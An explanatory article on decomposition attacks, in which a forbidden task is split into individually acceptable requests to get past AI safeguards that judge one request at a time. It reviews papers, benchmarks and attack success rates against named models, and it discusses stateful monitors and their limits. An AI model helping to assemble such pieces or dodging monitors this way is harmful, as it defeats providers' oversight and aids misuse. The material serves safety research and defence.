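# Splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking requests, and AI safeguards that judge one request at a time

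## Why a series of acceptable requests can add up to a forbidden result

A decomposition attack is a way of getting forbidden help from an AI model by asking for it in pieces. Each request looks acceptable, so a safeguard that judges requests one at a time lets it through. The attacker then puts the answers together, often where the model's provider cannot see them.

The companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, forbid some uses, such as getting help with biological weapons or with breaking into other people's computers. They enforce these bans with several layers of checks. Many are per-query safeguards, which judge a single request, answer or exchange without using earlier ones. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, call such defences stateless and write that most language model services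 rely on them. A stateful monitor also uses stored evidence from earlier requests and answers.

### What each safeguard sees

In refusal training, developers train the model itself to refuse forbidden requests, including disguised ones. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests this layer with its other safeguards switched off. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, reports that Astra refused 97.3% of a set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to beat its older models, but the gain is still large. However, the gain is in refusing disguised requests, and learning to recognize those gives a model no special reason to refuse a plain request for something harmless.

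Classifiers are separate AI systems that monitor the traffic to and from the model and can stop it. What they can detect depends on which part of the traffic they receive. An input classifier receives the user's prompt, an output-only classifier receives the model's answer without the prompt, and an exchange classifier receives the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had built a system with an input classifier and an output-only one, but its testers found answers that look harmless unless they are read alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a single exchange classifier instead. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in it over 226,000 queries, against 13 over 695,000 queries for the older pair. Two is too few to give a reliable ratio, but one would expect a classifier with more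 context to do better.

Checking more context also takes more computation. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a lightweight first screen that passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier. In a trial, the finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while the previous generation had refused 0.38%. OpenAI scans all conversations with Astra in a similar way. A fast classifier picks out anything that touches on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk, and a second model reasons about the policy and blocks the high-risk answers.

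A flagged request can still get an answer. In the scheme described in Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that classifiers flag. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic conceded that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

Account-level review is slower and looks further back. When an account crosses a risk threshold in OpenAI's monitoring, the company may put it through deeper automated review, sometimes with a human reviewer, and then restrict, suspend or ban it. Reviewers can act on a pattern, such as repeated attempts at the same kind of prohibited work. But the thresholds depend on what the monitoring has detected, so an account whose every request passes may never be reviewed.

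OpenAI's threat model for Astra, which describes the dangers its safeguards must address, includes a user who combines "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow.

### A salary that the chatbot never disclosed

Suppose a company's chatbot is allowed to give average salaries for groups of staff but not any individual's salary. A user wants to know what one colleague, Dana, earns. The chatbot refuses a direct request, so the user asks for the average salary of the five people in Dana's team and gets 60,000. Then the user asks for the average of the four people other than Dana and gets 55,000. The whole team earns 300,000 and the other four earn 220,000, so Dana earns 80,000.

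Both answers obey the rule. From the team average alone, Dana could earn anything from nothing to 300,000, and the other average does not include her. Banning one of the two questions would be arbitrary, since either is harmless when it comes alone and whichever comes second completes the subtraction. The subtraction itself happens on the back of an envelope. To stop it, a check would have to compare the second question with the first, and so would have to have kept the first. (Designers of statistical databases met this problem long before language models existed, and they call the practice of checking new queries against old ones query auditing.)

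The exact definition follows the same lines. For Sun and colleagues, a task counts only if the service refuses it when someone asks outright, and only if the attacker's own tools cannot finish it unaided. It must also split into at least two requests, each of which a stateless classifier *should* allow when it gets that request alone, from an account with a neutral record. No single answer completes the task, and the answers together do. In symbols, let I be the set of pieces that the task needs, and let C(q) be the pieces that a full answer to request q supplies. For requests q₁ to qₙ,

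- C(qᵢ) does not contain all of I, for any single i;
- C(q₁) ∪ C(q₂) ∪ … ∪ C(qₙ) contains all of I.

In the salary case I has two members, the team's average with Dana and its average without her, and each question supplies one.

The word "should" matters here because if a sharper classifier could rightly have blocked one of the pieces, the case is just a classifier's mistake, and the remedy is a better classifier. In a true decomposition, the pieces are requests that ordinary people make for ordinary reasons, such as a payroll officer's monthly request for team averages. Sun and colleagues conclude that no improvement in judging the current request alone can remove the ambiguity, which is hard to dispute given their definition. Researchers do have to show that the pieces in a given experiment are harmless in isolation, since that can be disputed. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark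 of such attacks on AI agents, three guard models judged every piece without access to the parent task or the neighbouring pieces.

The condition about the attacker's own tools excludes cases where the guarded model adds nothing. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this as misuse uplift, which is how much more often a harmful task succeeds with a strong guarded model than with a weak unguarded one alone.

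### Jailbreaks, escalation and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user disguises a forbidden request so that the model either fails to recognise it or treats it as one it must answer. The reply then contains the forbidden material. Anyone who understands the reply can see what is wrong with it, so there is something for a classifier to detect. The salary questions, by contrast, are not disguised.

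In gradual escalation, or a multi-turn jailbreak, the user starts a chat with an innocent request and moves by small steps towards an answer that the model would have refused at the outset. The transcript can look much like a decomposition, especially since a user may also ask for all the pieces of a split task in one chat. But escalation ends in an answer that is forbidden in itself, whereas a decomposition, as Sun and colleagues distinguish it, need not contain any prohibited answer.

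In prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. An outsider plants instructions in a message or web page, and an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account) reads them and follows them as if they came from the person it works for. OpenAI also uses the term for users' attempts to override a developer's instructions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) use the narrower sense in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* and define injection alongside decomposition. In a decomposition, the user has the harmful goal and hides it by dividing it, whereas in an injection the user's goal may be innocent and a single tool result contains the whole harmful instruction.

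The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Better detection of harm in single messages can help against disguised requests and planted instructions. But when each request in a series deserves to pass on its own, a defence must also take the earlier requests into account.

### One conversation, one account, many accounts

That memory can cover three spans. The shortest is one conversation. An exchange classifier already covers this span, as do the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested, some of which read the whole transcript as it grows. If both questions about Dana's team come up in the same chat, such a monitor can connect them, provided it was designed to look for combinations. If they come up in different chats, it cannot compare them. Even requests within a single conversation can be hard to link. Some of the traffic that reaches OpenAI through its programming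 interface carries no lasting conversation identifier, so the company's monitor for misbehaving agents cannot join those requests into one sequence.

A defence that covers a whole account can consider its separate chats together. Brown and colleagues assume a defender who can track a user's requests across sessions under a stable identifier and block the user once enough evidence accumulates. However, an account is only a proxy for a person. A business may serve thousands of customers through one account, which would combine their unrelated questions in a single history. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a safety identifier to their traffic so that it can trace a problem to one end user without acting against the others.

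At the widest span, the requests come from many accounts. Two people might each ask one of the salary questions and then combine the answers, so each account's history would contain only one innocent question. A campaign is all the requests that serve one harmful goal, whichever sessions or accounts they come from. To see the whole campaign, the provider needs linkage, the ability to tell that several requests come from the same party. Payment details, timing or similar wording may give hints, but Sun and colleagues point out that a group of requests the service has linked may include several unrelated users, or only part of what one user sent.

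The provider also keeps more of what people wrote each time it widens the span of requests it reviews together. Anthropic cited attacks spread across many requests as one reason for a new rule on retaining traffic to its strongest models.

### How to measure a monitor, and why rarity matters

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Most monitors give each case a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a case gets flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so researchers often also report the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

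Brown and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a freely downloadable safety classifier from Meta, on single prompts. It reached an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on prompts from split tasks, where 0.5 is chance. Pramod and colleagues built monitors to judge an agent's actions. When these monitors were given conversations to read, they reached 0.95 on decomposition attacks, though on different data. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with the idea that Llama Guard 3 did poorly on split tasks because it lacked context.

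None of these three measures takes account of how rare harm is. "Misuse is a rare event in the real world, but not in a benchmark," as Pramod and colleagues nearly put it; their own main set of decomposition transcripts has 582 harmful cases and 583 harmless ones. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would do splendidly there, with about 466 correct flags and 6 wrong ones. Now give the same monitor a million conversations of which 100 are harmful:

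| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The monitor is exactly as good as before, but it now produces 80 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one harmless conversation in 12,500, for there to be as many correct flags as wrong ones. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. That is reasonable for ranking monitors against each other, but a 10% rate would produce almost 100,000 wrong flags in the million conversations.

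The harm from a false flag depends on what the flag triggers. A provider can tolerate many false flags if each one only sends the exchange to a second, more careful classifier. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier, which used little compute, sent on about 10% of traffic. Getting an answer from a weaker model is a nuisance, but having an account suspended is much worse. Errors also accumulate over an account's lifetime. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and its mistakes are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Suspending people after a single flag would therefore soon shut out most regular customers. OpenAI's reviewers weigh a variety of signals before they act, yet the company still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool".

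## The first formal accounts: safe models in combination and leaked information

A 2023 paper on the limits of filters described decomposition attacks on language models under another name, and two papers from June and July 2024 took up the idea. One showed by experiment that two models can each be safe alone but unsafe together. The other gave a theory of how harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. It measured how much information the answers leak and proved that limiting the leak makes them less useful to honest users.

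### Two models that are each safe alone

Before releasing a model, AI companies test it for dangerous abilities, usually by itself. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied what such tests miss. Their attacker has several models available, chooses a model and a prompt at each turn based on all earlier outputs, and wins if some output eventually has the forbidden property. With only one model, this is ordinary misuse. Having several helps the attacker when the models have different strengths, as they did in 2024. The strongest models refused harmful requests, while weaker, freely downloadable ones would attempt almost anything but often did it badly. Many harmful tasks have one part that is difficult but harmless and another that is harmful but easy, so the attacker can give the first to a strong model and the second to a weak one.

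In one test, models had to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model from Meta, succeeded 2% of the time alone. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. When Llama 2 did every part of the split task itself, it succeeded 3% of the time, so the gain came from the second model and not from the splitting. Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus.

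The exact rates mean little because GPT-4 graded the programs and a language model had invented the tasks. But the same grader scored every condition, and grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The models are long obsolete, but the comparison with the weak model alone is still useful because it measures misuse uplift, and later benchmarks have applied it more carefully.

Finding a model safe on its own therefore does not show that it is safe in combination with other models. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test a new model together with others that attackers could use, and keep testing after release, because each new release creates new combinations and can make an unchanged model riskier. It is less clear how a developer should respond to a bad result, since the strong model in these experiments did nothing it was supposed to refuse. Jones and colleagues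 suggest weighing the benefits of an ability against its risks, which is sensible but leaves the difficult judgment to the developer.

### The case against judging outputs by their meaning

A year earlier, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge a model's outputs by their meaning. They define censorship as any mechanism that lets permitted text through and replaces the rest, for instance with a refusal.

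Part of their case comes from computability theory. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs are malicious and others are not, so no filter can classify every program correctly. This limit matters less in practice. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, and a filter could block any program it fails to verify. In *Position*, a revised version of the argument, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably. They also say it is unclear whether the field wants guarantees at all.

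A second result concerns models that can answer in a code that the user can read and the filter cannot. Any innocent text stands for a forbidden one in some code, so a filter that had to block forbidden content in every code the user *might* know would have to block all text, unless it forbade nothing at all. However, the theorem applies only to filters that read the output without the request. A filter that reads both, like the exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues later built, may detect that the user has asked for a code.

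The argument from composition is stronger. It concerns the decomposition attack, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. They write the forbidden text as w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where the e's are permitted pieces and S is the structure the user must supply to join them. Even a provider that allowed only pre-approved outputs would struggle to check every combination in advance, because 1,000 approved texts form about 8 trillion sets of five.

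But they also notice that the argument can prove too much. Every text is made of letters, which no provider can forbid, but a user who knows which letters to put in which order already knows the text. So the fact that permitted pieces make up a forbidden whole does not by itself show that the model helped anyone. Showing that requires measuring how much the user learned.

### How much an answer gives away

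Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) supply such a measure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary, such as a jailbreaker, tries to make the model produce a forbidden text, and each output is either forbidden or not. An inferential adversary wants to know something, and succeeds to the extent that the model's answers shift the adversary's beliefs towards a forbidden conclusion, whether or not any answer contains it. The paper's first version, *A False Sense of Safety* (2024), explains the idea with the game Twenty Questions. A player who has to find a number from 1 to 100 learns more on average by asking whether it lies between 1 and 50 than by asking whether it lies between 1 and 10. Seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the number, and none of the first six answers has to reveal it.

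Let q be the forbidden question, a\* its correct answer, and h the record of the attacker's exchanges with the model. Then p(a\*|q) is how strongly the attacker believed in a\* beforehand, and p(a\*|h,q) is how strongly the attacker believes in it now. The impermissible information leakage is

IIL = p(a\*|h,q) × log [ p(a\*|h,q) / p(a\*|q) ].

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. In the example of Dana's salary, suppose the user starts with 16 pay bands that seem equally likely. After seeing both averages, the user is certain of the right band, so the leakage is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ (1/16)), or 4 bits. An answer that left the user's belief in the right band at 1/16 would leak nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

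The factor in front of the logarithm gives little weight to large relative changes that hardly matter. A belief that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and one that rises from 0.001 to 0.009 have both grown ninefold, but only the first leaves the attacker fairly sure of anything. The formula gives about 2.9 bits for the first and 0.03 for the second. If a question has several forbidden answers, the total leakage is the sum over those answers. Permitted answers do not count, so an attacker who becomes convinced of a harmless or wrong answer has gained nothing by this measure.

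Glukhov and colleagues tried the measure on 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A filter had flagged all of them as unsafe. A small attacking model put related questions to a larger model behind filters, and the researchers compared the probability that the small model gave to the correct option before and after this exchange. On biology, the average leakage was 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another. An established jailbreak method, adapted to the same test, averaged 0.43 and 0.28. The gaps were smaller on chemistry, and one of them could easily have been due to chance. The experiment shows that researchers can measure leakage over several answers, at least for multiple-choice questions, but a comparison with one jailbreak method cannot show that splitting questions works better in general.

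### A budget for leaks

To limit leakage, the provider puts a mechanism between the model and the user that can change or withhold answers. Glukhov and colleagues call it a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if the expected leakage over k exchanges is at most ε for any k questions the attacker chooses and any starting beliefs in a set the provider specifies. This limits only the average, so an expected leakage of 0.01 bits could mean that one user in 400 learns all 4 bits about Dana's salary while the others learn nothing.

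Their example of such a mechanism withholds answers at random. It passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank. If L is the most that any single answer can leak in expectation, then

t = ε / L, or 1 if that is smaller.

With L at 4 bits and ε at 0.4, a user gets the answer one time in ten. The user can ask again, and each attempt is independent, so after 22 attempts the chance of having received the answer at least once is 90%. A limit on the leakage per answer is therefore of little use without a limit on the number of answers.

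For k answers from a mechanism that keeps each one to ε, Glukhov and colleagues give the bound

total leakage ≤ kε + D,

where D measures how much the answers depend on one another once the secret is fixed. If D is zero, the bound grows in proportion to the number of answers. To keep the total at 0.4 bits over 10 questions, the provider has to set ε at 0.04, and users get one answer in a hundred. Over 100 questions they get one in a thousand.

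D is zero when, for example, every answer follows from the secret alone. But the average for Dana's team also depends on the other four members' salaries. Suppose those salaries could be almost anything and give no hint of hers. Then either average alone leaks almost nothing, but the two together leak 4 bits, and only the D term in the bound accounts for this. The random mechanism might not help either. The chatbot already refuses the direct question, so no single answer leaks much to this user. L is therefore tiny, t is 1, and the mechanism lets both averages through.

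The proof of the bound also has a gap. Its last step treats a sum over the forbidden conclusions as if it covered all conclusions, and a small example contradicts the stated result. Suppose Dana's pay has a 1/16 chance of being high and is otherwise equally likely to be middling or low, and only "high" is a secret. The user asks whether her pay is high or middling, and then whether it is high or low. Her pay determines both answers, so D is zero. Each answer leaks 0.057 bits in expectation, so the bound allows a total of 0.114. Together they leak 0.25, because two yeses reveal that her pay is high.

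The provider can fix both problems by including in its set of starting beliefs those of someone who has already heard the other answers. To a user who knows what the other four earn, the team average leaks all 4 bits, so L is 4 and the mechanism withholds the average nine times in ten. Each answer then leaks at most ε whatever came before it, so k answers leak at most kε. The drawback is that the provider has to treat every user as if they already knew the other answers.

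### What honest users lose

A payroll officer who wants the team average for a monthly report now gets it one time in ten. If blank answers are worth nothing, random withholding reduces the model's value to a fraction t of what it was, for honest and dishonest users alike.

A cleverer mechanism might do better than withholding at random, but Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit for any mechanism that keeps the leakage per answer to ε. For every forbidden question and every set of starting beliefs,

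what an honest user learns from an answer ≤ ε + H + R.

Here H is how uncertain the answer to the honest user's question would remain if one already knew the answer to the forbidden question. R is how much the model's answer reveals about *permitted* answers to the forbidden question.

This limit does not restrict someone who asks for the office's opening hours. Knowing Dana's salary would not settle the opening hours, so H is large. For an accountant who needs Dana's salary for a tax form, knowing the salary leaves nothing else to find out, so H is zero. Every possible salary is a forbidden answer, so R is also zero, and the accountant can learn at most ε. The closer an honest question is to a forbidden one, the more a tighter bound restricts what the person asking can learn. In biology or computer security, many of the people with such questions would be working on defences.

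### Who lists the secrets, and whether anyone can compute the leak

The theory takes the forbidden questions, the forbidden answers and the attackers' starting beliefs as given, so in practice the provider has to supply them. This is easy for salaries but much harder for biology, where the same fact may help with a vaccine and with a weapon. Glukhov and colleagues want safety benchmarks, which now mostly count refusals, to state which conclusions are harmful. In their own later experiment, they treated the correct option of each multiple-choice question as forbidden. Mistakes in the list of forbidden questions would be serious, because the guarantee does not cover a question left off it.

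No one can calculate the leakage for a real model in open-ended use either. With multiple-choice questions, the attacking model's probabilities can be read directly. But if the forbidden answers are all texts containing, say, working malware, nobody can list them. To find L, the provider would also have to search for the worst case across every possible question and every starting belief in its set. In the first version of the paper, Glukhov and colleagues replaced the calculation with a search guided by a model's relevance scores, and people judged the results. They suggest that a provider could use the attacker's entire initial uncertainty about the forbidden answers in place of L. This is cautious, but it makes t smaller, so honest users lose still more answers.

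Some of a measured leak may come from the attacking model's own knowledge. In the first version's experiments, the attacking model gave more relevant answers to harmful questions after splitting them up, even when a copy of itself answered the parts. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from drawing out knowledge it already had. Comparing beliefs before and after an attack would wrongly count this as leakage. Jones and colleagues controlled for this by also running the split tasks with a single model doing every part.

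The simplest way to cap the total information leaked would be to adjust each answer to what the user has already received. Designers of statistical databases can do this exactly in some cases, but Glukhov and colleagues call it unrealistic for public chatbots, because a user can open a new conversation, use another account or switch to a different model. If that model belongs to another company, as in many of the pairs that Jones and colleagues tested, neither provider has the whole history.

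## The Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses: measuring how much split requests help

Brown and colleagues point out that the two experiments from 2024 used requests that an attacker would not need to split. By 2025 the leading guarded models would answer the kind of question that Glukhov and colleagues had used, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not refuse the example tasks from Jones and colleagues. Brown and colleagues designed the Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to avoid this problem. They first published it in June 2025 and later revised the paper to cover newer models, including GPT-5.

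### Why older tests could not measure the problem

To measure misuse uplift, researchers need tasks that an attacker cannot already do with free tools. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, was too easy for this. After a simple jailbreak, most of the models Brown and colleagues tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks.

Other tests had the opposite fault. Glukhov and colleagues took their questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test that also covers computer security. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing. The questions are related to dangerous subjects but do not break the providers' rules, so they cannot show whether an attacker has got round a safeguard.

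Brown and colleagues therefore wanted tasks that a weak unguarded model fails and a strong guarded model refuses, but that a strong model would get right if it were willing to answer. On a set T of such tasks, the misuse uplift is

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. Guessing on a question with four options succeeds 25% of the time. If the weak model is only guessing, an attack that reaches 45% has an uplift of 20 percentage points.

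### From 4,800 candidate questions to 50

Brown and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, and they remark that it complied with many of these requests. This produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which several strong models that would answer such questions all agreed. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused 1,227 of these. The last filter kept only questions that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. (An appendix instead describes 7,500 candidates over three rounds, but ends with the same 50.) The same process also produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

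The answer key consists of the answers the strong models agreed on, and one of those models, GPT-4.1, also wrote the questions. Brown and colleagues report that across ten models, scores on the new biology questions closely tracked scores on other biology tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. So the new questions do seem to test knowledge of biology. But the same pattern would appear if strong models made the same mistakes, and an attacker who got the agreed answer would then have learned something false.

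### How much splitting helped

In the main test, the attacker's own model was Qwen2.5-7B, which scores about as well as guessing on these questions. It could send the guarded model up to twelve requests per question before choosing an answer. Brown and colleagues also tried four kinds of jailbreak with the same limit. The last column below gives the gain from splitting over guessing (25%) or asking the guarded model outright, whichever scored higher.

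| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split | Gain from splitting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 20 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 17 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 28 points |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 21 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 26 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 15 points |
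| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 4 points |

GPT-5's score rose from 1.3% when asked directly to 45.3% with split requests, but a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the direct score is far below what guessing would give. Measured against guessing, the uplift is about 20 points. Some of that could come from the splitting itself, so Brown and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B do every part of the work alone. It scored between 28% and 33%, which leaves 12 to 18 points for GPT-5's answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct score is low partly because the filter selected questions that Claude models refused. GPT-5 wasn't used in the filtering, so its near-total refusal is better evidence that guarded models do reject these questions.

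Splitting added little where the model would answer anyway. It raised o3-mini's score from 77.7% to 82.0%, and on WMDP, where refusals are rare, it lowered accuracy. Splitting evidently recovers answers that refusals would have withheld, rather than making a model better at biology. The uplift formula doesn't show this difference because it compares every attack with the weak model alone. By that formula, o3-mini has the largest uplift from splitting in the table, about 57 points, but an attacker would get 53 of them by asking it the question directly. When splitting is instead compared with the better of two simple options, using the weak model alone or asking the target model directly, the largest gains came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both refused some questions and answered others, whereas Brown and colleagues write that splitting is most effective against the safest models.

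The best of four jailbreaks did better than splitting on six of the seven models, though picking the best of four favours the jailbreaks. On GPT-5, the newest model, splitting did better by a wide margin. An improved version of the splitting attack reached 50.6% on GPT-5 and also overtook the jailbreaks on o3 and GPT-4o. The GPT-5 result is only weak evidence of a trend, but it is what one would expect if developers have become better at training models to recognise disguised requests, since split requests don't rely on disguise.

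But the pieces did not all look harmless to the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42% of them and GPT-5 only 48%. Sun and colleagues count a decomposition only if a classifier should allow every piece. The scores fit two explanations. Many of the refused pieces may still have looked dangerous, in which case per-query safeguards were already helping and could help more. Or the models may have refused questions that a student might ask, in which case a less cautious model would have helped the attacker more.

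### When the attacker's own model is stronger

Qwen2.5-7B was a small model even in 2025. When Brown and colleagues gave the attacker larger models that anyone can download, the uplift shrank. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5, but 85% with Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, partly because it had refused some questions when working alone. The questions were too hard for small free models, but some large ones could answer most of them. Any uplift figure depends on the attacker's alternatives and becomes outdated as they improve.

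Brown and colleagues reply that a weak model can stand in for a person without much expertise, whom the guarded model might still help a great deal. That is plausible, but the benchmark does not test it on people. Brown and colleagues also argue that a provider's faster hardware or better tools could help even an attacker who has an equally good model. This matters for long projects, such as searching a large program for flaws, but makes little difference for a multiple-choice question.

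The benchmark's small size also limits its precision. If we treat the 50 questions as a sample of all the forbidden biology questions someone might ask, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap between GPT-5's split score and guessing is nearly three times that, so it is probably real, but the smaller differences between models may be noise. In cybersecurity the uplift was modest, partly because the models refused fewer of the questions. That set has 15 questions, so a single answer moves the score by almost 7 points.

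### Later tests of the same idea

Outsiders must apply for the questions, according to Brown and colleagues' code page for *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, the paper's original title. The nearest later tests use their own tasks. An attacker given four options can sometimes find the right one by elimination, so Sun and colleagues use tasks whose results a computer can check by running them, since working code is harder to get by luck. A guarded service refused all 491 of these tasks when asked outright, but an attacker completed 262 by splitting them.

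*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 harmful goals, each split into five questions. The same unguarded model split every goal and combined the answers, so only the model answering the questions changed. GPT-5.2 answered 79% of the questions without any refusal, partly refused 19% and refused 2% outright. GPT-5 was far less compliant on BSD, but the goals and grading differ, so this does not show that the newer model is laxer. Four language models then judged which of two combined results would help more with the harmful goal. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models could give more help than smaller ones. Some of the judges often disagreed with each other, and their judgments are relative, so a result judged more helpful may still not work.

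Liao and colleagues also try to prove why better models should be more useful for this. Let R be the chance that the combined answers produce something forbidden, and R\* the same chance for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. Let d be how far the real model falls short of the ideal on an average answer, in nats (a unit of information, like the bit). For k pieces,

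|R − R\*| ≤ √(kd/2).

As d shrinks, R must approach R\*. If the training data contains the scattered ingredients of a forbidden result, R\* may be high, and a good enough model will then be dangerous when its answers are combined. But two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information once its right-hand side reaches 1. With five pieces, this happens at d = 0.4. For an answer of 400 tokens (words or parts of words), that is a shortfall of 0.001 nats per token, probably much smaller than any real model's. The theorem makes the idea precise, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

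BSD requires guarded models to refuse its questions, but some current models may not. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the tested models' refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on biology tasks that experts had written to resemble misuse. An attacker using a model at the bottom of that range would rarely need to split a request.

### Catching the pieces one at a time

The second half of Brown and colleagues' study tests how well detectors separate requests based on BSD questions from those based on WMDP questions, which served as the harmless class. When the researchers trained Llama Guard 3 on a fifth of the requests of both kinds, its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.89 on jailbreaks and from 0.60 to 0.76 on split requests. This test favors the defender, because the training examples come from the same attacker and subject that the detector will face.

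If each piece is harmless in itself, the detector must be relying on traces of the parent question, such as its topic or wording, to reach an AUC of 0.76. It would be just as likely to flag a student who happened to ask the same thing.

### A record of each user's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of requests. Their detector gives every request a suspicion score and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer, a short record attached to the user's account. When a new request arrives, a language model reads it together with the buffer and decides whether the user is trying to do something harmful. If it decides they are, the service refuses all further requests from that user.

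Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the latest ones, as long as the pieces of a forbidden task look even slightly worse than ordinary requests. The researchers assume that the language model can read about 30 requests at a time, so if it read only the latest, 30 harmless requests in a row would push everything else out. Suppose ten of a user's 400 requests, evenly spaced, belong to a forbidden task. The latest 30 will contain fewer than one of the ten on average. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a scorer with an AUC of 0.76 will put about three of the ten into a buffer of 30, and a scorer with an AUC of 0.60 will put in one or two. In the salary example, a scorer that rates any question about pay as mildly suspicious would keep both questions about Dana's team, even with hundreds of questions about opening hours between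 them, while a scorer that rates both as ordinary could easily lose one.

For the test, Brown and colleagues simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. A harmful user's history mixed harmful requests with harmless ones in a set proportion. The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the reader, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, which has 8 billion parameters. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but better at connecting them, which suggests that a history is of little use to a model that cannot reason about it. Some of these histories were easier to flag than a real case. If one request in ten is harmful, a history of 400 contains about 40 harmful requests, over three times as many as the attacker could send for a single question in the main test.

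Brown and colleagues also measured what happens as harmful requests become rarer. They set the threshold to catch 90% of harmful cases and recorded the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct:

| Share of harmful requests | Precision, single requests | Precision, with buffer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

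(The paper also lists a "false-positive rate" for each case, but those numbers are 1 minus the precision, so they give the share of flags that are wrong.)

Judging single requests becomes hopeless when harmful ones are rare, as expected. The buffer's precision barely changes, which Brown and colleagues consider a strong point in its favour, but the bottom row of the table makes that doubtful. If the histories held at most 400 requests, as in the main test, then at one harmful request in 4,000 most of the supposedly harmful users had no harmful request on record, so no detector could have identified them from their histories. A detector that flagged everybody would also have steady precision, equal to the share of harmful users in the sample. The steady figures in the table may reflect little more than that. Even at face value, they mean that more than four in five flags fall on innocent users,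 whom the defence then cuts off.

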